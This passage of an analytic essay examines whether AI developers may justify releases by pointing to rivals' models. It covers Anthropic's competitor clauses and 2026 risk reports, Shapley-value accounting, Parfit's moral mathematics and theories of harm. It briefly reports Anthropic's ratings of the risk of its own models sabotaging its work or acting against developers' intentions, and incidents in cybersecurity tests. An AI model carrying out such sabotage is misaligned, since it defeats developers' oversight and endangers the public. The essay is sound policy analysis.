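The marginal harm is 2 units at first, 2.8 after one year, 3.4 after two and 4.7 after five. A developer that must build expensive safeguards when the figure exceeds 3 would not need them on release day but would need them within two years. If B is open-weight, the figure stays at 2, assuming nothing else changes, because B will remain available.

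It also matters whether the developer can reverse its own decision. If A is closed, its developer can restore the safeguards once B is no longer available. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival even requires it to do so when the rival strengthens its own safeguards. If A is open-weight, its developer has used a temporary fact about B to justify a permanent release. This seems a good reason to let closed rivals justify only steps that a company can undo, and to ask that an equivalent open-weight model already exist before a company does anything permanent.

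European rules may be closer to the strict version. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when it assesses security risks. They find it less clear whether the company may do the same for safety risks, such as what users do with a model through its ordinary interface.

The strict version counts only downloadable models, so it permits much less. A developer whose model is better than all of them gets no allowance, however many closed competitors it has. The facts are also easier to check, because anyone can download a rival model and test it.

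### Anthropic's policy since October 2024

In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when judging how dangerous its own were, with only a narrow emergency exception. According to Williams and colleagues, the October 2024 revision of its policy added a broader competitor clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept it as a footnote. Under this clause, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

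The footnote is attached to the rule on changing the policy. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. So lowering a safeguard because of a rival would have meant rewriting the policy. Even with the footnote, the policy kept its 2023 baseline for judging how dangerous a model was.

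Until Version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic promised by default to have adequate safeguards whatever others did, and the footnote allowed an exception. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ from its own commitments. It recommends that the industry have protection that would stop even well-funded attackers from stealing a model or reliably getting around its safeguards. It thinks this probably means security at about level 4 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the "ASL-3" measures it already uses against simpler weapons, extended to more kinds of use. In version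 2.2, Anthropic had designed the security part of ASL-3 to withstand non-state attackers.

Version 3.4 adds duties when Anthropic relies on the comparison with rivals. They apply if it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and if it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems make its own share relatively small. It must then report:

- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
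- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic assesses all its relevant models together. If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Version 2.2 required only that the Board consult the Trust. The disclosures apply whenever the argument matters "partly", but if its role isn't major, the two executives can still approve the report alone. The extra approval is also for a report that appears every three to six months, not for a particular release.

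In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic describes what it will do in three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

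Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in the case that prompted the rewrite, where a careless competitor has a model as capable as its own. It calls its commitments high-level and limited, and says it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

In the scenario where Anthropic leads, it commits to delay only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close, so uncertainty about rivals favours going ahead. In the two-model example, A's marginal risk is 6 − 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that B comes out alongside it. At 50% that is 4, which is above the limit of 3 that requires expensive safeguards. A developer that calculated its marginal risk would therefore have to build the safeguards. One that followed a rule like Anthropic's would have made no promise to wait, because a 50%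 chance of a rival is not clear evidence that there won't be one.

### The 2026 Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. For each threat, it aimed to assess both the marginal risk of Anthropic's systems, beyond the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute risk", the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

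This is an unusual meaning of "absolute". Suppose A's developer has safeguards that remove three quarters of the added harm, and B's developer has none. Actual harm is 16.5, but it would be 12 if both developers behaved like A's. A's developer would report the 12 as absolute risk, so a careful company with careless rivals could truthfully report a low absolute risk in a dangerous world. The figure is still useful because it lets other companies see what would happen if they copied A's developer.

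Anthropic rated the risk in February as follows:

- sabotage by its own models: very low but not negligible;
- automated research: very low;
- known types of chemical and biological weapons: very low but not negligible;
- new types of such weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty.

The company concluded that its work up to then passed a cost-benefit test for society, because continuing kept it in a position to do several potentially beneficial things.

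According to The Next Web, the second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the report again covers both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. In a later document about its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also rated the risk from automated research low, with less confidence than before, and the risk from biological weapons low but not negligible.

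The August report shows why companies find comparisons with rivals attractive. Anthropic estimated the danger from new biological weapons by multiplying three probabilities. Mowshowitz reports them as a 1–10% chance that a given well-funded group or state tries to build a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful weapon is used, deliberately or by accident. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for one group, and between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 for ten groups, the same range Mowshowitz gives for the overall risk. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and he thinks even the top is too low. Anthropic might reasonably be more certain about whether a rival's model would help such a group just as much.

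Anthropic does not seem to have needed that comparison to justify a decision in either report. In February it relied on low risk and the benefits of its continued work, and in August it made the same argument, with every threat still rated low. The policy requires the extra analysis and disclosures only when industry-wide risk is high, so ratings like these would not trigger them.

Competitors can still affect the decision by changing how much benefit Anthropic adds. According to Mowshowitz, the August report's list of benefits includes the example Anthropic sets, its support for safety legislation such as California's SB 53, and its long delay in releasing its Mythos Preview model widely. These are valuable partly because other companies do less of them. If every developer were equally careful, the world would lose less without Anthropic. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an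 argument about risks, so this comparison with rivals can support a decision without counting as one.

A comparison with rivals' releases would also have been little help in assessing Model 2, the most capable system in the August report, which Anthropic uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report's statement that there are currently no plans to release it. The main worries about an internal model are that it might sabotage its developer's work or speed up AI research dangerously. No outside attacker has to choose between Model 2 and a competitor's product, so the argument about redundant filters doesn't apply.

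There is also no good evidence that another developer has publicly invoked its clause. Williams and colleagues describe what the clauses allow but name no company that had used one by October 2025. According to Axios, OpenAI was instead slowing the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. But the lack of announcements doesn't prove much. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to acknowledge invoking their clauses, whereas a company with a test like Meta's could rely on its rivals' releases without ever crossing a threshold that calls for an announcement.

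### Criticisms of version 3 and Anthropic's replies

Some critics object that a policy which depends on competitors no longer binds the company. Mowshowitz thinks developers have lost the discipline of making if-then promises in advance and keeping them. If a model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless, he expects Anthropic or another leading company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects them to be careful with a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would let a developer relax its rules on good evidence, but he thinks the evidence should have to be much stronger than it is now, especially when a release is waiting.

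Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that the old promise ignored a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on several developers and Anthropic controls only one of them. After readers of version 3.0 asked for clearer language, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy in April 2026 to state that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This addresses the fear that the policy forbade a pause, but it doesn't satisfy critics who want to know in advance when Anthropic would pause, because being free to pause doesn't mean that Anthropic ever will.

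Anthropic replies to criticism about moving thresholds by saying that its policy is a living document and that it publishes every change. The July revision is a good test of that reply because it concerned a baseline. If AI progress stayed steady only because AI tools made up for a slowdown elsewhere, it might be dramatically faster than it would be without those tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold for automated research, because there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. That is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could be doing a great deal of the research before the threshold is crossed.

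The threshold also matters for competition, because the commitments about taking the lead apply only to models that cross it. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios in August that it would be notable if other companies slowed down while Anthropic, which he placed essentially in the lead, did not commit to an internal pause. He thought Anthropic would then probably be first to reach AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The policy's promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead does not yet apply, though it seems to cover this situation. Anthropic says its models can't yet replace all its researchers and that progress has not doubled, so by its own definition it has no highly capable model.

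Others doubt the evidence behind the ratings. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. It recommended a larger survey, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence.

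By August Anthropic had reported on a new test, described by Mowshowitz, in which models had to find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. But it also admitted being less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in capability. Under version 3, Anthropic has to explain how it compares with its rivals, and ask the Board and the Trust for approval, only after it has judged the industry-wide risk to be high, so a mistaken "low" would also let it skip both steps.

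Outside reviewers could reduce the dependence on Anthropic's own judgement. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at other times. It did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz was otherwise pleased with how much Anthropic disclosed, but he thinks the Trust should request a review next time.

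## The case for judging all developers' releases together

Models A and B together add 8 units of harm a year, but withdrawing either one alone would remove only 2. Each developer, taking the other's release for granted, can therefore truthfully report adding 2 units. The remaining 4 units would disappear only if both models were withdrawn, so neither report includes them.

People who favour joint assessment argue that if a total of 8 is too much, the small amounts in individual reports don't make it acceptable, and the remaining question is how to reduce it.

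### Three developers and one catastrophe

An essay in the newsletter *The Real AI*, evidently by the AI researcher David Scott Krueger, calls marginal risk another excuse to keep building dangerous systems. He imagines a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another one is just as careless. He thinks the second laboratory's carelessness obviously doesn't make the first's conduct acceptable.

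The example is persuasive, but the marginal risk in it isn't small. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is 1.99%, and the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points of that, so anyone who assessed its marginal risk honestly would condemn it too. The harder cases for joint assessment are those where the dangers overlap.

Krueger also argued that because there are three to ten leading AI developers, depending on how one counts, each developer's marginal risk should naively be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

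A reader replied that one developer's marginal risk could be far smaller than that. Suppose there are three developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone. Each has only a 10% chance of aligning its system (making it pursue what people want) well enough that it doesn't. They are equally likely to get there first, and the first system decides everyone's fate, because an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones. With *n* developers,

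*chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one developer builds such a system. The formula gives 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.28% for three. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total rather than a third.

The reader's proposed correction strengthens the essay's conclusion. The three developers are interchangeable, so each can truthfully say that it adds 2.88 points to what the other two would do anyway. Their reports sum to 8.64 points, while the total chance of harm is 89.28%. A fourth developer of the same kind would add less than 0.6 points, and all four could then report that figure, so each developer looks safer as the number of reckless developers grows.

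Krueger accepted the correction and added two qualifications. First, overlap matters less when the risks are small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such a system instead of 80%, the total risk would be 2.67% and the third developer would add 0.88 points, almost exactly a third. Second, the developers use similar technology, so their risks are correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that all three build the dangerous system, and otherwise none does. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% whether there are one, two or three developers, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

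Another reader objected that companies justify building advanced AI by saying that they improve the odds, and that nobody justifies it by saying that one more reckless company hardly matters. Krueger answered that he was attacking the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard, not any particular person's reasons, but the objection exposes an assumption in the calculation. If the third developer instead had a 50% chance of aligning its system, the chance of catastrophe would be about 76.1%, roughly 10 points lower than with only the other two developers. Any third developer with better than about a 19% chance would lower the total, provided its presence didn't make the others hurry or cut corners.

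Joint assessment has to allow for such a developer, and also for the possibility that all three believe they are the careful one. Someone assessing the three together can see that they can't all be safer than average, but a developer assessing only itself has no way to check this.

### Dividing the total

It is hard to say how much of the joint harm of 8 belongs to A. Each release would cause 6 on its own, but adding those figures gives 12, which counts the overlap twice. Each adds only 2 if it comes last, and those figures total 4, which leaves the overlap out.

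The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing a total so that the parts add up. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and note how much the total rises when each arrives. Do this for every possible order, and give each contributor its average:

*share of one contributor = average, over all orders of arrival, of (total after it arrives − total before)*

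A and B can come in two orders. A adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. B's share is also 4, and the two shares add up to 8. Each of the three identical developers comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3, or 29.76 points.

| How to count each contribution | A and B: each | A and B: sum | Three developers: each | Three developers: sum |
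|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if it were alone | 6 | 12 | 72 points | 216 points |
| As if it came last | 2 | 4 | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Shapley value | 4 | 8 | 29.76 points | 89.28 points |
| Actual joint total | | 8 | | 89.28 points |

This method divides responsibility fairly because identical contributors get identical shares, a contributor that never changes the total gets no share, and nobody can reduce their share by claiming to have come last. However, it would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model.

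The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are already going. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If five rescuers share the credit equally, each is credited with saving twenty people, which is more than ten. So you join, and the ten people die, even though four rescuers were enough to save the miners. The Shapley value also credits each rescuer with twenty, because each makes the difference only when he arrives fourth, which happens in a fifth of the possible orders.

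The careful developer raises the same difficulty. Alone, it would create a 40% chance of catastrophe. If it joins one reckless developer, it lowers the chance by 4.8 percentage points, and if it joins two, it lowers the chance by about 10.3. The Shapley value is the average of these three changes, with a third of the weight on the hypothetical case in which the careful developer has no rivals. That average assigns it about 8.3 points of added risk, even though its withdrawal would make everyone less safe.

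A developer's share can also fall without any change in its model. Suppose a third model, just like A and B, raises the yearly harm from 18 to 18.5. The joint harm is now 8.5, and each developer's share drops from 4 to about 2.8. If a policy required expensive safeguards whenever a share exceeded 3, adding another dangerous model would exempt all three developers. A policy that limits shares therefore needs to limit the total as well.

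Dividing the harm does not divide the blame either. In a later draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) warned against assuming that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. Two people who murder someone together don't each deserve half of what a single murderer would.

### Harm that a group does together

The moral idea behind joint assessment comes from another case in the 1984 chapter. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, so judging each act only by its own effects leads to the absurd conclusion that neither man did anything wrong. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

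The three developers who all succeed or all fail are in much the same position as the gunmen. Each reports zero, and together they create a 72% chance of catastrophe. A and B are a milder case because each does add something, but half of their joint harm is of this kind. (Cases in which one cause gets in before another raise further questions about excuses and the law.)

The principle needs a rule for who belongs to the group. Parfit chose the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes Fred Astaire, since X and Y could have prevented the harm without him. The rule can give strange results for AI. If both developers bought their chips from a single supplier that could have refused them both, the smallest group would be the supplier alone, which would exclude the developers.

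Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, offers a more promising test, which is whether the act itself tends to cause the harm, even if on this occasion the harm would have happened anyway. People often overlook this possibility and assume that an act can matter only through the difference it makes or through the agent's membership in a group that does harm. X's bullet passes this test, but Astaire's dancing doesn't. By the same test, a model that could guide someone through making a weapon belongs in the joint assessment no matter how many other models could do the same, while a translation app from the same year stays out. Petersson says he is explaining what the principle commits people to, not proving it true.

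Parfit gave up the principle in a rough, unfinished 1988 draft, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what a group does. He still thought that X and Y together had acted wrongly. But if wrongness depends on the facts alone, it didn't follow that either had acted wrongly by himself. If neither knew about the other, each can be blamed because he expected to shorten a life. The difficult case is a gunman who knows for certain that the other will fire. AI developers are more like that gunman, because they follow each other's releases closely.

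This retreat weakens the case for joint assessment less than it might seem. A regulator who sets one rule for both developers controls both releases, so the difference her decision makes is 8. She can compare the world under her rule with the world without it, as in any other marginal assessment, and needs no special principle about groups. The philosophical dispute matters for a single developer, who controls only one of the releases and wants to know whether the total should affect its choice.

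### Many small contributions

So far the contributors have been few and large. AI risk might also grow through hundreds of small steps, such as minor updates and modified copies of open-weight models, none of which makes a noticeable difference. Parfit gives the example of a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end the day in agony, but each torturer can say that no one noticed what he did.

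Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered such excuses without blaming anyone for what a group does. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarizes his argument with the example of buying a chicken. One purchase will probably change nothing, because shops and farms don't respond to a single sale. But they do respond at some threshold, say by raising another *N* chickens for every *N* sold. A customer who doesn't know where the threshold lies has a 1/*N* chance of triggering *N* deaths, which in expectation is as harmful as ordering one chicken's death directly.

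By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't excuse an update by saying that its effect on risk was too small for the developer's tests to detect. A hundred such updates may together make an attack feasible, and if they do, one of them will have crossed the threshold, though nobody may ever know which.

Nefsky replied to this argument that some collective harms have no such point. No single footstep ruins a meadow, and if there is no fact about which step did the damage, there is no probability of taking that step to use in calculating expected harm. Hedden goes further in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, arguing that some collective problems don't depend on triggers at all, and that expected value fails even in some that do, because they involve infinities.

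How much this matters for AI probably depends on the kind of harm. A bioweapon attack succeeds or fails, and people can estimate how much a model changes the chance of success. Damage to public debate is more like the meadow. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives damage to the information environment as an example of a risk that seems inherently hard to quantify. An assessor who can't say how much one model adds to such a harm may still be able to say that all models together have caused a lot of it.

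Even where the argument about triggers works, it supports joint assessment less than it seems to. The expected effect of one purchase equals the average effect only if the customer has no idea where the threshold is. In the three-developer calculation, the average is 29.76 points, but a developer that knows about the other two adds only 2.88. Parfit noted in 1988 that average and marginal effects can differ, and thought that people should then go by the marginal effect. So a developer with evidence that its release makes only a small difference can say so, but it can't claim that the release makes no difference merely because nobody can see one.

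### A shared limit on risk

The obvious remedy is to cap the total, though other industries usually cap the risk per unit of activity, such as an hour of flight or a year of a plant's operation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that American aviation guidance calls for no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. In British nuclear safety, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

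These limits allow the total risk to grow with the number of flights or plants. If airlines fly 50 million hours a year, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour will happen about once in twenty years. That may be tolerable because regulators know roughly how much flying there will be, and a crash doesn't bring down every other plane. But regulators don't know roughly how many AI models will be released, and any of several models could cause a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

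Parfit used a nuclear example to show how a limit on each part can fail. Suppose engineers ignore any chance of catastrophe at or below one in a million, and every component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing catastrophically. With 100,000 components in service, there will be a catastrophe about every ten days. This happens even though every engineer follows the rule, because the rule doesn't account for the number of components.

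Caputo and colleagues similarly write that research on risk management tends to concentrate on each AI company's own process, but "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". They explain that nobody can yet give the total risk because companies use different and sometimes incompatible methods, which makes it hard to see how much each system contributes, and because systems might interact to cause harms that no single company foresaw. They recommend numerical estimates where possible, partly because these let risk managers draw up "risk budgets" that balance safety against cost.

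A budget for the whole industry would need a rule for dividing it, and the choice of accounting method matters a great deal. Suppose a regulator caps the total that A and B may add at 4 units and allows each developer 2. Suppose also that whatever safeguards both developers adopt reduce all the figures in the same proportion.

| What each developer must bring down to 2 | Figure before safeguards | Harm the safeguards must remove | Total the two models then add |
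|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds alone | 6 | Two thirds | 2.7 |
| What it adds if it comes last | 2 | None | 8 |
| Its Shapley value | 4 | Half | 4 |

If each developer measures only what its model adds to the other's, both comply without doing anything and the total is twice the limit. Measuring each model alone is stricter and more expensive than the regulator intended. The Shapley value meets the limit exactly, but calculating it requires knowing what each model would add with and without the other. A's developer can estimate the 6 by itself. The overlap also depends on B, so an outside body with access to both models, such as a government institute, would have to calculate it.

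A shared allowance also has to accommodate developers who release later. Giving it to whoever releases first encourages developers to rush, and here the first unprotected model would use 6 units, more than the whole allowance of 4. Equal shares avoid that, but the existing shares have to shrink when a third developer arrives. The developer of a closed model can make room by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. An open-weight model keeps using its share for as long as people have copies, so a regulator would have to count many years of harm against that share at the moment of release.

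Caputo and colleagues call who sets the limit an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide. But it warns that estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable and that thresholds can encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, so for now it recommends using thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. A shared budget strengthens that incentive, because a company that underestimates its own risk can use part of the budget that should have gone to its rivals.

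### When the others do not cooperate

No such budget exists, and one developer can't create it alone. Suppose B's developer refuses to take part. If A's developer still removes half the harm its model adds, as the bargain requires, the yearly total falls only from 18 to 17. Even if it withdraws A, the total is 16, still above the 14 that the regulator would allow. Since A's developer can't bring the total within the limit on its own, it can't use the limit alone to decide what to do.

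One answer is that a developer should do its share even if others don't, just as people think they should pay their taxes even though others evade them. This rule is simple, and it means that no developer can use another's misconduct to justify its own. But it may require large sacrifices for little benefit.

Suppose safeguards remove three quarters of the harm that releases add. The first developer to use them prevents 1.5 units of harm, and the second prevents another 4.5, because attackers no longer have an unprotected model to turn to. Suppose also that each developer's safeguards cause a loss to society of 2 units, from the money spent and the harmless requests refused. Harm and losses then total 18 units if neither developer uses safeguards, 18.5 if one does and 16 if both do, so the safeguards are worthwhile only if both developers use them.

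Parfit's 1988 draft illustrates this with a picture, built on a case from the philosopher Donald Regan, in which higher ground represents better outcomes. The two developers are standing on a small hill with a bigger one nearby. Any step that one of them takes alone leads downhill, but together they could reach the higher summit. Parfit contrasts this with a flat valley, where one person's restraint alone makes no difference to the outcome. There, he argues, each person should hold back if there is even a slight chance that enough others will too, because doing so might make things better and can't make them worse. If holding back alone would make the outcome slightly worse, the valley becomes a low hill, and whether to hold back depends on what the others are likely to do.

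A second answer makes the duty conditional, so that each developer does its part only if the others do theirs. In 1984 Parfit described such an agreement, in which everyone promises to act well on condition that everyone else makes the same promise. Nobody risks being the only one to hold back, and each person knows the agreement won't take effect without their promise. He thought unanimity would be hard to obtain in large groups, which is less of a problem with three to ten developers. Each developer would also have to trust that its rivals' safeguards work as described, or have some means of checking.

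Without an agreement, "only if the others do" is too lenient, because two developers who both wait for the other will wait indefinitely. Let *q* be the chance that B's developer adds safeguards, whatever A's developer decides. If A's developer adds them too, it prevents 4.5 units with probability *q* and 1.5 otherwise, so it can expect to prevent

*4.5q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 + 3q*

This exceeds the cost of 2 whenever *q* is above one in six, so a developer that thinks its rival will probably be careless, but isn't sure, should still act first. If the safeguards cost 3 units, the developer would need to put *q* above one half. If they cost less than 1.5, it should use them whatever the rival does.

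All this assumes that developers care about the total harm, but companies also care about profits, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Krueger distinguished between two cases in which different remedies could work. If a single project already carries an enormous risk of extinction, its own developer has a selfish reason not to go ahead. The situation then resembles a stag hunt, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others will, so assurance that the others will cooperate may be enough. With smaller risks it is more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by defecting whatever the rest do, so promises achieve little unless somebody enforces them.

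A third answer is therefore that a developer who can't fix the problem alone should press for rules that bind everyone. Parfit provided a basis for this in 1984, when he argued that someone who has done the best he could by himself hasn't necessarily done what he ought, because he should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could do better. If he could have persuaded that group to do better, he ought to have done so. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are one attempt at this.

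A company can lobby for safeguard rules for years without result, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it tried hard. Lobbying is also a poor substitute for safeguards. A rule requiring both developers to have safeguards would prevent 6 units of harm a year, and A's developer can prevent 1.5 now by itself. If it dropped its safeguards to stay influential, its influence would have to raise the chance of such a rule by 25 percentage points just to make up for the harm. It could more easily justify keeping its safeguards and lobbying for the rule, at least while the safeguards are cheap.

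A developer that presses for common rules should also help others estimate the joint harm, which takes little effort. Nobody can work out the joint figure of 8 from two reports that each give a marginal figure of 2. The developer can publish what its model would add with no rival present, alongside its own view of its marginal risk, and give an outside body enough access to estimate the overlap. It can do this even if every other company refuses.

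## Does it excuse a developer that someone else would have done it?

Suppose each of the 8 units of harm that models A and B add each year is one injured person. Two of the eight victims were injured by attackers who needed A, two by attackers who needed B, and four by attackers who could have succeeded with either model. Suppose three of those last four attackers used A and one used B.

A's developer can tell three of the five people attacked with A's help that they would have been attacked anyway. It has no such excuse for the other two, whose attackers needed A. Philosophers have debated this excuse for decades, usually using examples of gunmen and weapons scientists, and judges have ruled on versions of it.

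### Who harmed the other four victims?

The most widely discussed definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, supports the excuse. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen. The closest world is the one that differs least from ours, so if A's developer had not released it, B would still be on sale. The account amounts to marginal harm with a rival-inclusive baseline, applied to one person at a time.

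The counterfactual account of harm gives strange answers when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. In a case of preemption, a gunman shoots a man whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot a moment later. The man would have been no better off without the first shot, so the account implies that it didn't harm him. In Parfit's case of overdetermination, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so the account implies that neither shot harmed him.

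The three victims are in the position of the man with a gunman on the roof, because their attackers used A and never had to turn to B. If an attacker had taken the same instructions from both models, the case would be like the two simultaneous shots. Either way, the account implies that neither release harmed four of the eight people. The table compares it with two rival accounts. (It counts only the harm done by the releases. The attackers harmed all eight.)

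| Account of harm | Harmed by A's release | Harmed by B's release | Harmed by the two together | Harmed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparison | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Plural harm | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Causal account | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Hanna defends the counterfactual account against the objection from preemption, and its verdict that the first gunman harmed nobody is less outrageous than it sounds. He may still have acted very badly, because he meant to kill and couldn't be sure that the second gunman would shoot straight. But this doesn't settle much about A, because its developer doesn't want anyone to be hurt and, if B really is certain to be available, didn't risk making those three people worse off either.

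The account also counts some acts as harmful that most people would not. If Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs he would have enjoyed, her decision harms him because he would have been better off without it. A filter that blocks a biology student's innocent question harms the student in the same sense. This is fine for someone weighing harms against benefits, but awkward for anyone who thinks harming people is much worse than failing to help them.

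A case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross shows that the excuse doesn't require a rival. A coach with a violent temper chokes a player, whom he would have dismembered without his anger-management training. The player is better off than he would have been without the choking, so the choking counts as harmless. A developer could likewise defend weak filters by saying that it would otherwise have released the model with none. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, blocks this defense by comparing an act with leaving the person alone. The act harms them if they end up worse off, so the coach harms the player. However, if A's developer had done nothing, the three attackers would have used B, so on its face this baseline leaves the excuse about rivals intact.

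Neil Feit answers that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. He builds on the suggestion of Parfit's that the case for joint assessment uses. The harmful group is the smallest set of events such that, if none of them had happened, the victim would have been better off. The two releases seem to be that set for the four victims, but each attack is also an event, and its victim would have been fine without it, so the smallest set contains only the attack. The two releases count only if the definition accepts any set that meets this condition but would stop meeting it if any event were removed from the set.

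Petersson's deeper objection, in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018), is that Feit makes the wrong comparison. The opposite of "both models were released" is "at least one wasn't", and if only one had been released, the four people would still have been hurt. So the two releases together make no difference to them either. Petersson would therefore give up plural harm and keep the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse. This objection weakens joint assessment less than it weakens Feit's view, since a regulator with authority over both releases can block both.

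Other philosophers drop the comparison with what would have happened and say that an event harms someone if it causes them to be badly off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this causal account that measures harm against a historical baseline, roughly how the victim was doing before. On this account, A's release harmed the five people whose attackers used A, and B's release harmed the other three. These add up to the full eight without a Shapley value.

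But the causal count can change without anyone being safer. Suppose A's developer adds a filter that stops the three attackers who could use either model, and they all switch to B. A's count falls from 5 to 2, B's rises from 3 to 6, and eight people still get hurt. On the causal account, A's developer has harmed three fewer people. People who disagree about the excuse are really disagreeing about whether the filter was worth adding when it protected no one, and a definition of harm can't settle that.

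In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley argued that every existing account of harm faces serious counterexamples and that moral theorists would do better without the notion. The facts about the releases can be stated in full without it. There are 18 victims a year with A, including the 10 who would be hurt with neither model, and 16 without A.

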